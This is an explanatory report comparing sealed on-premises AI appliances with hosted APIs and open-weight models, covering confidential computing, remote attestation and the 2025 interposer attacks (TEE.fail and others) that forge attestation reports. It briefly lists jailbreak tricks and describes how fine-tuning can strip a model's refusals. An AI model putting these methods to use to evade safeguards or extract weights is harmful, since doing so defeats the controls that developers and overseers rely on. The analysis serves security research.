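# Do sealed, turnkey AI systems reduce misuse and tampering compared with open deployment?

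## What is a sealed AI system, and what is it compared with?

A sealed AI system, or sealed appliance, combines hardware, an operating system, an AI model and an application in one package. The supplier delivers it complete, and the customer can neither inspect nor change its internals. It suits banks, hospitals and government departments, because law or policy often stops them from sending data to somebody else's computers. The main alternatives are a hosted API (application programming interface), where the customer sends requests over the internet to a model on the provider's servers, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A customer who cannot change a system cannot remove its protections, but whether this makes sealed systems safer in practice is disputed.

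Sealed systems are older than modern AI. A computer appliance is a machine built for one purpose, such as filtering network traffic, storing files or blocking spam, and it ships with a single combination of hardware, operating system and application. The name comes from household appliances, which their owners don't normally service or reprogram. The owner of a general-purpose computer chooses the operating system, adds and removes programs, and has to make the parts work together. The appliance buyer gives up that freedom in return for a machine that works as soon as it is plugged in ("turnkey") and support staff who already know every part of it.

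Sealed and open systems are often the same kind of computer inside. Some makers build the function into a special chip, but many take an ordinary computer running Linux and close off everything except the one interface the customer needs. "Sealed" therefore describes what the supplier has tried to close off, not how well those restrictions work.

### Weights, safeguards, fine-tuning and jailbreaks

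The most valuable part of an AI system is its model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy study of open-weight AI, that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

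A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers can build some safeguards into the weights by training a model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Whoever operates the system can add others outside the model, such as screening what users type and what the model returns, watching accounts for suspicious patterns, and closing them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the screening, and has no account for an operator to watch or close.

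Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might use it to teach a model the firm's drafting style. Fine-tuning on different data can undo a model's refusal training, and Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, which standard tests often miss.

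A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user submits) that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It doesn't change the model's weights. Known tricks include writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that rarely appears in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Developers train models to resist known tricks, but attackers find new ones. In late 2025, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A jailbreak requires only a way to submit prompts, so people can try one on a sealed machine as easily as on an open one.

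### The forms in which AI reaches a customer

Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale from fully closed to fully open, according to what the user can access. Their scale omits closed systems installed on the customer's own premises, an option that is fairly new for the strongest closed models. In July 2026, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) still listed Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as available only through a vendor's cloud. On 2 December, Amazon (2026) announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* that customers could run Claude models in their own data centres.

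They do so through AWS AI Factories, computing equipment that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, installs and operates in the customer's building. OpenAI's models are coming to the same equipment, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer provides space, electricity and cooling, and AWS keeps a management link from the equipment to its own cloud, so the arrangement is a cross between an appliance and a hosted API. Google's equivalent, Google Distributed Cloud, runs Gemini models on the customer's site and can be either connected or air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks.

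Some hosted APIs let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, but only by the methods the provider offers. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) calls these APIs "gray-box".

| Form | Where the weights are | What the customer can change | What users can ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box with one fixed application | On the customer's premises, closed to the customer | A few settings | Only what the application offers | A clinic's dictation machine with a built-in model (hypothetical) |
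| Sealed box that accepts any prompt | On the customer's premises, closed to the customer | Settings, and the customer's own programs that call the model | Anything, subject to the safeguards | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud; Claude in an AWS AI Factory |
| Hosted application | On the provider's servers | Account settings | Whatever the application accepts | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Hosted API without fine-tuning | On the provider's servers | The customer's own programs that call the model | Anything, subject to the safeguards | Claude through Anthropic's API |
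| Hosted API with fine-tuning | On the provider's servers | The same, plus the model's behaviour within the provider's limits | Anything, subject to the safeguards | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on Alibaba Cloud |
| Open weights | On the customer's machines | Everything, including the weights and the safeguards | Anything | DeepSeek R1; Meta's Llama 4 |

The same model can appear in several rows. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) documents that Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B for anyone to download and also sells hosted fine-tuning of the model. Any restrictions on the hosted version therefore apply only to customers who choose to keep using it.

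### Turnkey but not sealed

Many products sold as "AI appliances" run open-weight models that the customer can replace. The blog post *What Is an AI Appliance?* (2026), by Digital Matters, describes the typical product as a small computer with a lot of memory, an open-weight model and a user-friendly interface. At the expensive end, Helix's *Private AI Appliance* advertises a $175,000 server with eight Nvidia graphics processors and all the software preloaded. The buyer can swap models with "no vendor approval". Helix names security teams among its likely customers because, it says, the leading commercial APIs increasingly refuse their work. Defenders who handle live attack material may have a fair complaint, but a model that never refuses their requests would also help an attacker.

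Other sellers also acknowledge how open their machines are. eRacks (2026) ships servers with standard open-source software and tells customers that they can update any piece of it independently. Qualcomm's *Appliance components* describes an "AI appliance box" as a Linux computer onto which customers load applications and models. Campus Technology's *Lemony Introduces On-Prem AI Device for Enterprises* (2025) reports that Lemony's "AI in a Box" comes with 16 open-source models and can be updated quarterly over USB.

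An air gap alone does not make a system sealed. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes a system for US government agencies that runs on isolated networks, but the agencies train the models and own the resulting weights. The isolation blocks outside network traffic but does not limit what the agency does to the model.

Locai One, a British product, is harder to classify. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Locai Labs launches on-premises AI appliance for UK* that it combines Nvidia hardware with the maker's own operating system, governance tools and models, as a sealed appliance would, and that a UK government AI unit was trying it out in August 2026. But its first model is a compressed version of an open Nvidia model, so anyone who wanted to alter the model could start from the original instead. The label "appliance" is therefore a poor guide to whether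 a system is sealed, and a better test is whether the customer can replace or retrain the model inside.

### Sealed, narrow and monitored

Discussions of "locked-down" AI often conflate three properties. A system is sealed if the customer cannot change it, narrow if it does only one job or a few very similar ones, and monitored if somebody watches how people use it. Each can occur without the others. An air-gapped box that accepts any prompt may be sealed, but it will still help write a blackmail letter if its safeguards fail to distinguish that from a legitimate request such as drafting a contract, and the supplier will not see either request. A hospital that downloads open weights and logs every query from its doctors has a monitored system that is not sealed.

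A system's narrowness is stronger when it comes from the model than when it comes from the application. A model that can only classify X-ray images has no other abilities to abuse. A dictation machine built on a general language model is narrow only because the application passes nothing but dictation to the model, so a user who gets past the application can use the general model. If such a machine never writes malicious software, that is mostly because the application is narrow. The seal helps by keeping the customer from replacing the application.

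The value of monitoring depends partly on who does it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises Gemini service gives customers audit logs and access controls. These logs help an employer catch an employee who misuses the system, but they are much less useful against misuse by the employer.

### Four adversaries, and two kinds of wrongdoing

Whether sealing an AI system reduces misuse and tampering depends on who the adversary is. The customer, the organisation that bought the system, may want to copy the weights, remove the safeguards or use the system in ways the supplier forbids. The customer's staff or users have legitimate access but may want to use it for purposes that both the supplier and the customer oppose.

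An outsider may break in over the network or steal the machine, and the harm they can do depends largely on what it holds. Ollama, one of the programs that eRacks preinstalls for running models, has an interface that accepts prompts as well as commands to create, copy and delete model files (*OllamaDrama*, 2026). An outsider who reached an unprotected copy could use the model and alter it. Closed weights are also a target for theft, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

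Customers also worry about the supplier, an adversary that discussions of AI misuse easily overlook. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that large companies were limiting their use of advanced models for fear of losing intellectual property. AWS addresses this fear with an on-premises Claude service that keeps customers' data out of reach of both AWS and Anthropic, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. However, protecting customers from the supplier can weaken protection against misuse by customers, because a supplier that cannot read its customers' prompts cannot see which ones are harmful.

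Misuse means using a system for harm, whether or not anybody has altered it. A bank clerk who gets the bank's unaltered AI box to write fraudulent emails to customers is misusing it. Tampering means changing the model, its safeguards or the software around it against the supplier's intention. A technician at the same bank who disables the filter that would have blocked those emails is tampering. Bengio and colleagues define tampering more narrowly, as secret interference with a system's development.

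Tampering often enables misuse, but it can also cause harm when no user means any, as when an intruder alters a model so that it gives wrong answers to honest questions. Whether a change counts as tampering depends partly on the supplier's intention, because a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence invites changes. A company that fine-tunes such a model to write better code is not tampering, but one that trains away its refusals usually is.

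### Two rival claims

Supporters of sealing argue that it removes ways to do harm, because customers cannot fine-tune away a model's refusals without access to its weights, or disconnect its filters without access to the surrounding software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* gives this some support. It preliminarily concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as people gain more access to a model and its components. However, the study covers access to AI models in general, and the protection a sealed system offers also depends on how well the seal keeps people out.

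Critics argue that sealing a system only hides its flaws, keeping honest researchers from finding them while determined attackers take the box apart. This is the old complaint in computer security against "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Mitchell reports a related argument from Nvidia for open models, that independent reviewers can find vulnerabilities and unintended behaviour that a single organisation might miss. Nvidia has open models of its own to promote, but Bengio and colleagues also think that open release makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, though not certain.

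Supporters of sealed systems mostly have in mind a customer or user who wants to do harm, while critics mostly have in mind an outsider who attacks a customer who doesn't. Both could be right about the same system if it stopped its owner from removing the model's refusals but had a flaw in its network software that let an outsider in.

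## How does a sealed appliance stop its customer from copying or changing the model?

A supplier can encrypt a model's weights before shipping them, but the machine that runs the model has to decrypt them first. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too immature for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. The decrypted weights therefore have to be in the memory of a computer in the customer's building, and on an ordinary computer, the administrator can read anything in memory.

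Confidential computing uses processor features to keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner or administrator should not be able to read them. Engineers call the protected area an enclave or, if it holds a complete simulated computer with its own operating system, a confidential virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host computer's operating system and the network. Such an attacker could be a customer who has bought the server and wants to copy the weights.

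The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model the paper adopts, aims only to make an attack by the machine's owner not worth attempting, rather than impossible.

### How the model gets its key

The protection has to come from hardware, because an administrator could use other software to disable a software-only lock. Intel and AMD both sell processors with the necessary features. But a large model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need protection too. Some Nvidia GPUs can decrypt data internally and switch off the debugging functions that would expose it. A designer can instead attach an unprotected GPU to the main processor's enclave, but then the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is not fully secure. A supplier that certifies one exact server knows which of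 these features that server has, but certification can't rule out a flaw in the chips.

When the server starts, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the model. Changing a single character in any layer changes its fingerprint. These fingerprints, called "measurements", identify the software that started, but they don't show whether an attacker later took control of it through a bug.

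The weights arrive as an encrypted file. The customer can copy the file but cannot use the copies without the key, although a thief might keep one in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption years later. If the supplier uses authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, the machine will also detect any change to the file.

The next step is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report that shows a distant party which software is running on it. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a checking service, the verifier, sends the confidential virtual machine a random number that it will accept only once. The virtual machine returns a signed report that combines this number with the measurements and the security state of the processor and GPUs. The random number prevents a customer from recording a good report and replaying it later from an altered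 machine. The verifier rejects the report if the firmware or software differs from the approved versions, if someone has switched off a security feature, or if the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.

If the report passes, a key-release service sends the model's key, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting prompts. The customer can see the prompts and the answers, but not the weights.

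This process also prevents most changes. If a customer edits the program around the model to remove a filter on its answers, the program's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, so the key never arrives and the model doesn't run. The customer can't fine-tune the model either, because they have no readable weights to train. However, the check covers only software inside the virtual machine, so the customer can remove a filter that is part of an application running outside it. The customer can also wipe the server and install an open-weight model, because the seal protects the supplier's model and not the machine.

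### What a matching report does not prove

Attestation shows that a machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is secure. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that the company's design does not protect against, including vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, a malicious image from the model's supplier, a compromised administrator of the key service, physical attack, and side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing. For instance, a bug in the code that reads incoming prompts might let a customer run commands inside the virtual machine, where the weights are readable, while every attestation report still passed verification.

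Old software is a particular problem. If a supplier finds a flaw in version 1 of its program and ships version 2, a customer who kept version 1 can still run it. Its measurements match a version the supplier once approved, so the service will release the key unless someone has removed version 1 from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and warn that it could be devastating. Someone therefore has to maintain the list for as long as any machine can request a key.

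Attestation does not show how people use the model. A bank's appliance produces the same report whether a clerk uses the model to summarise contracts or to write fraudulent emails.

The protection also depends heavily on who controls the key-release service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the guarantee fails if anyone but the model's owner hosts the service and only software rules protect it, because the host could bypass those rules. In Nvidia's flow, the supplier still loads its keys into a key-management system on the customer's premises, under a release policy the supplier defines. That seems safe only if something stronger than a software rule protects the system, such as tamper-resistant hardware or its own enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND study on securing model weights as in effect requiring the key-release service to run in an enclave for models with dangerous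 capabilities.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google's connected on-premises service, Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected, puts most of this into practice. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer orders the server directly from Dell in one exact configuration. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies every part of it, including the power cords.

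| Part | Required specification |
|---|---|
| Server | Dell PowerEdge XE9680, weighing 113 kg and drawing up to 11 kW |
| Processors | Two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+, with 64 cores each |
| Memory | 2 TB of DDR5 |
| GPUs | Eight Nvidia H200, with 141 GB of memory each |
| System drives | Two of 960 GB, mirrored |
| Data drives | Eight self-encrypting drives of 15.36 TB: six for the confidential virtual machines, two for system functions |
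| Network | Two dual-port 100-gigabit adapters |
| Security parts | Trusted Platform Module 2.0; Dell's Secured Component Verification |

The Trusted Platform Module is a chip that can store start-up measurements. Secured Component Verification lets a buyer check that the parts in the delivered server are the ones that left the factory.

Before Google sends a technician, the customer temporarily installs Ubuntu Linux, runs Google's validation program with full administrator rights and sends Google the results. The customer also supplies the server's service tag and the ID numbers of its data drives. A dishonest customer could presumably use those rights to forge the results, so the later steps matter more. The technician visits the site and replaces Ubuntu with Google's software. After that, the service relies on remote attestation.

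Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection to maintain that attestation. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. So a customer who unplugs the network cable to work on the server undisturbed has half an hour with a running model. A long internet outage also shuts down the model for honest customers.

The customer's own programs reach the model through two interfaces, one for sending prompts and one for listing the available models, and neither allows retraining. The customer's firewall must let the server contact Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check", which, judging by its name, probably checks for answers that copy existing text. Google's guide to the service does not explain how the virtual machines obtain the key to the weights. A reasonable guess is that they follow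 Nvidia's published flow.

The connected service was still in preview in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* restricted it to evaluation and testing in 15 countries and barred customers from disclosing the model's output to third parties. In June, the documentation listed only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google Cloud had announced in April that its latest Flash models were available in preview on newer Nvidia GPUs.

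### Checking a machine that never connects

Google made the air-gapped version generally available in August 2025, when the connected version was only entering preview, SiliconANGLE reported. That year, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, with no equivalent from Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude followed in December 2026. By then, Google's air-gapped service offered Gemini 3.5 Flash and open models such as Mistral's and Google's own Gemma, according to *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026).

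An air-gapped server can't send Google a heartbeat, and Google does not appear to have published how it attests Gemini there instead. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how a customer downloads the platform's software, carries it in on a portable drive and verifies it with a checksum, another kind of digital fingerprint. This lets the customer confirm that the software arrived intact, but Google learns nothing about the machine that runs it.

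Attestation can work without the internet. The verifier and the key service can both run on the customer's premises, and Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* advises air-gapped sites to store the reference data for checking GPUs in advance. But stored data goes out of date. If Nvidia revoked a certificate, or a supplier removed a flawed version from its approved list, an isolated site would keep releasing keys until someone brought in the update. A customer who wanted to exploit the flaw would have good reason to keep the update out.

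Cirrascale, an American cloud company that also supplies Gemini on a Google-certified Dell server, makes stronger claims. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He said that if anyone violates the confidential-computing protections, the machine shuts down, stores a marker, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. If a server must never connect to an outside network, Cirrascale updates the model by replacing the whole server.

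This is a seller's account of its own product, and Cirrascale (2026) mentioned neither the volatile memory nor the shutdown when it announced the service. The claim about memory is plausible if it refers to the decrypted weights, but hard to take literally, because an isolated server has to reload the model from somewhere after a power cut, presumably an encrypted copy on its drives. Without such a copy, the customer would have no model until somebody delivered it again.

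Google also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. A partner can run that system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and can block Google's updates, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*. Google has not given a launch date for Gemini there. The large gap between 12 months and 30 minutes may reflect who runs the machines, since a partner has less to gain from stealing the weights than some customers would. It also shows that the strict heartbeat is not technically necessary.

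### Designs for other suppliers

Other model developers can follow Nvidia's reference architecture, a published blueprint for running closed models on machines that the customer controls. Nvidia considers the biggest risk for these developers to be that the infrastructure's owner will steal the weights. It argues that confidential computing can protect the developer's model, as a hosted API does, while also protecting the customer's data, as running open weights on the customer's own machines does.

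Under the blueprint, the model developer prepares a virtual machine with remote login disabled and no administrator command line, as Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies. Someone must register the fingerprint of that exact image before the key service will release a production key. The operator of the physical server can still turn it off or cut its network connection, but should not be able to read the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory. A separate application developer, working under the customer's data policy, is responsible for the gateway and the application that pass prompts to the model. A model developer that wants its filters to keep working when the customer is hostile therefore needs to put them inside the virtual machine.

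The protection seems to slow models only slightly. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, they ran at up to 98% of their unprotected speed, so some may have run slower. Setup is less convenient. Nvidia validated the design with Fortanix key-management software on Dell servers with two AMD processors and eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Its guide recommends the long-term-support release Ubuntu 24.04 for the host computer, but according to the same guide, that release's standard packages lack the necessary confidential-computing support. Operators have to install modified versions or use a newer release, as Nvidia did in its validation. The guide also makes the model developer responsible for hardening the virtual machine, and attestation cannot check how well the developer has done it.

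In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the conditions that a developer attaches to its weights. The standard keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed, through an exchange much like Nvidia's. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an OPAQUE executive says that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The developer can also withdraw access later. A broker can stop the next launch by withholding the key, but a running model already has its key, so cutting it off immediately would need something like Google's heartbeat.

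OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the standard, and an implementation could pass them all without using a confidential-computing chip. The tests check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says that it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the standard works, but a customer can't open a server in Google's data centre, as they could one in their own building. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips. Pogorelec points out that if an attacker extracts a signing key from one, the forged reports will carry valid signatures.

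## Can a customer who holds the machine break the seal?

A skilled and determined customer can probably break the seal. In 2025, academic teams broke the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under 50 euros in one case and under $1,000 in another. The attacks require physical access to the server, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre, but a customer who has bought a sealed appliance already has it.

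A customer who has the machine can also spend months trying to break the seal in private, while a dishonest technician in a data centre has to work quickly and avoid being seen. The supplier has to keep the weights from every customer, because a single thief could pass copies to everyone else. Film studios had the same problem with encrypted DVDs, since every player had to contain the means to decrypt the disc.

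Processor designers mostly meant enclaves to protect against hostile software, such as a compromised operating system, rather than against whoever holds the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes them this way and notes that designers have given up physical protection in return for speed. Intel's earlier enclaves, on personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 MB. To support up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, according to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. With this method, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, as long as the key doesn't change. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can't read it directly but can spot repetitions and learn from them, much as a reader of coded letters might guess that the scrambled word at the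 end of each one is the sender's name.

### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks exploited this weakness using interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks targeted Intel SGX, which protects parts of a program, and Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
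| Server memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 (older) | DDR5 (newer) |
| Features broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Access to protected memory | Attestation keys recovered | Attestation keys recovered and reports forged, including for Nvidia GPUs |

KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that the weakness is in the hardware, so software can't easily fix it. Intel and AMD issued fixes after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same researchers. Battering RAM defeats those fixes, according to *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk summary from Graz University of Technology.

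WireTap recovered the keys that sign SGX's attestation reports, so an attacker could pass off an exposed machine as a protected one. Both attacks worked only on DDR4 memory, but a few weeks later, in October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which worked on the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

Chuang and colleagues tested TEE.fail on 5th-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. On Intel, they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. On AMD, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest protection switched on. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues argue that a computer hobbyist could now build it from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the host computer's operating system,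 which the owner of an ordinary server has.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that, when TEE.fail was disclosed, there was no evidence anyone had used it outside research. The demonstrations targeted keys, blockchain services and small AI applications, not the weights of a commercial model.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

A key-release service relies entirely on the signed report from the machine that requests a model's key. Someone who extracts a signing key can therefore send a convincing report from an unprotected computer, receive the model's key there and decrypt the weights.

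The same forgery also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, which depends on the processor's. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members all keep the same master key in their enclaves, and obtained the key by breaking into one enclave.

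A supplier can limit the damage by accepting reports only from chips it has registered. The chipmaker's certificate ties each signing key to one chip, so the supplier would reject reports signed with a key stolen from an unregistered machine. But this does not stop a registered customer from attacking their own appliance, and breaking one appliance is enough if every customer receives the same model.

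Some attackers don't need to open the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovers the secret seed for the keys that sign their reports. Milan dates from 2021, so this is weak evidence about newer chips, but a verifier that still accepts Milan machines may have to treat their reports with suspicion.

### The chipmakers' reply

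AMD does not plan to fix the weakness, because it considers physical attacks "out of scope" for SEV-SNP, as it explained in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Security researcher Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

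People on both sides of this question can cite documentation. Intel (2026) rates its protection against physical attacks as "partial" for keeping data secret and absent for preventing replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory. The partial protection holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, for example by stealing a memory module, and not if they can watch the data change. But the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says, without qualification, that TDX protects virtual machines from physical attacks.

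Nvidia's promise is the hardest to reconcile with the results. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail was disclosed, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and gave interposers on DDR memory as an example. It excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and it is hard to call an attack sophisticated when a hobbyist could mount it for under $1,000. However, the white paper leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the processor's maker, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop an interposer.

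The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud data centre. The cloud company has a reputation to protect and little to gain from stealing from its customers, and its guards and cameras can keep out most people who would tamper with the hardware. That leaves the chip to stop hostile software. With a sealed appliance, the customer may control both the machine and the building, so a chip that isn't designed to resist physical attacks may not stop the person the seal is meant to keep out.

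Confidential computing may still deter most customers. A hospital that broke the seal would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its AI system for weights it has little use for. But the $1,000 cost of equipment would not deter a rival developer or an intelligence service that buys an appliance through a front company. The remaining deterrents are the skill required and the fear of getting caught.

### Does this apply to the Gemini appliance?

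Google publishes the specification of its connected Gemini appliance, so anyone can compare it with the hardware that TEE.fail affects.

| | Gemini appliance, Dell XE9680 version | Affected by TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ (5th generation) | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable, and Xeon 6 |
| Memory | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Attestation | Uses Intel's SGX attestation services | SGX and TDX reports |

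The processor generations and memory come from Intel's notice, and the attestation results come from Chuang and colleagues. All three rows match, so it is fair to infer that the appliance's processors share the weakness. That inference is based only on the parts, and nobody appears to have reported a break of the Gemini appliance itself.

In Google's design, Google manages the software, so a customer would also have to take control of the host's operating system. Google may run further checks that it hasn't published, but its description doesn't suggest that the heartbeat can detect an extra circuit board.

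The same doubt applies to the automatic shutdown that Cirrascale claims for its Gemini server, because the shutdown helps only if the server detects the intrusion. The comparison also doesn't cover the newer Gemini hardware, with XE9780 servers and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, that Dell describes in *A Partnership Made for Data Control*.

### Readable weights in GPU memory

An attacker might also target the GPUs, where the weights are held most of the time. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, note that Nvidia's confidential computing restricts who can read GPU memory but does not encrypt its contents. The GPU reads the weights repeatedly as it produces an answer, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Jain and colleagues conclude that someone who probed the hardware directly could still recover readable weights. This is probably much harder than tapping a server's main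 memory, because a data-centre GPU's memory is in the same sealed package as its processor rather than in a removable module.

The connections around the GPU are easier to reach. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed whole neural networks just by observing the traffic between a server's processor and its GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode now encrypts that link. But according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic between the GPUs stays unencrypted in eight-GPU servers of the Hopper generation, while Blackwell encrypts it.

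Outsiders struggle to judge how complete this protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of Nvidia's system, calls it a major step forward but finds that, for some messages to the GPU, the system encrypts the content but not the metadata. It adds that Nvidia's proprietary components still make the system hard to analyse.

### Lessons from phones

Developers have shipped models inside phones and other devices for years. Many store the model unencrypted, according to *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), so anyone who controls the device may be able to copy it.

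Most phones have a protected area, usually Arm's TrustZone, but it was not built for large models. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) note that one common version offers 32 MB of memory. Even TinyLlama, a very small chatbot model they tested, takes up 1,169 MB. They also note that TrustZone has suffered serious attacks.

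Designers have responded by putting only part of the model in the protected area and leaving the rest outside, sometimes in disguised form. Researchers have repeatedly broken such schemes. In some, the disguised weights keep patterns that reveal the originals. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) defeats a different safeguard, in which the protected part checks the GPU's results by inserting calculations for which it already has the answers. An attacker who learns to recognise these checks can answer them correctly and alter everything else without alerting the model's owner.

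Server appliances avoid this problem because their confidential virtual machines can hold the whole model. Phones may eventually do the same with Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture. In simulations by Abdollahi and colleagues, it increased the number of instructions the processor executed by at most 22%. But they also assume that nobody attacks the hardware, which is a weak assumption for a phone because its owner has physical access to it.

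### The hosted API

A customer of a hosted API never has the hardware, so they can't attach anything to the server's memory. They can still try to imitate the model by collecting its answers, or try to break into the provider's network.

People other than the customer can still reach the machine behind a hosted API. Jain and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run their models in other companies' data centres, mostly without confidential computing. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard. These risks are real, but the provider can choose its cloud company, inspect its security and move elsewhere. A hosted API therefore keeps the people who use the model away from those who can open the machine, while a sealed appliance puts both in the same building.

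### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough fix would be new memory encryption in the processor. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Software can hide some of the repetitions that deterministic encryption reveals. Intel suggests adding random values to sensitive data and changing them every time the program writes to memory, which takes extra storage. Adding randomness only once is not enough, because the same kind of attack still works, though it takes longer.

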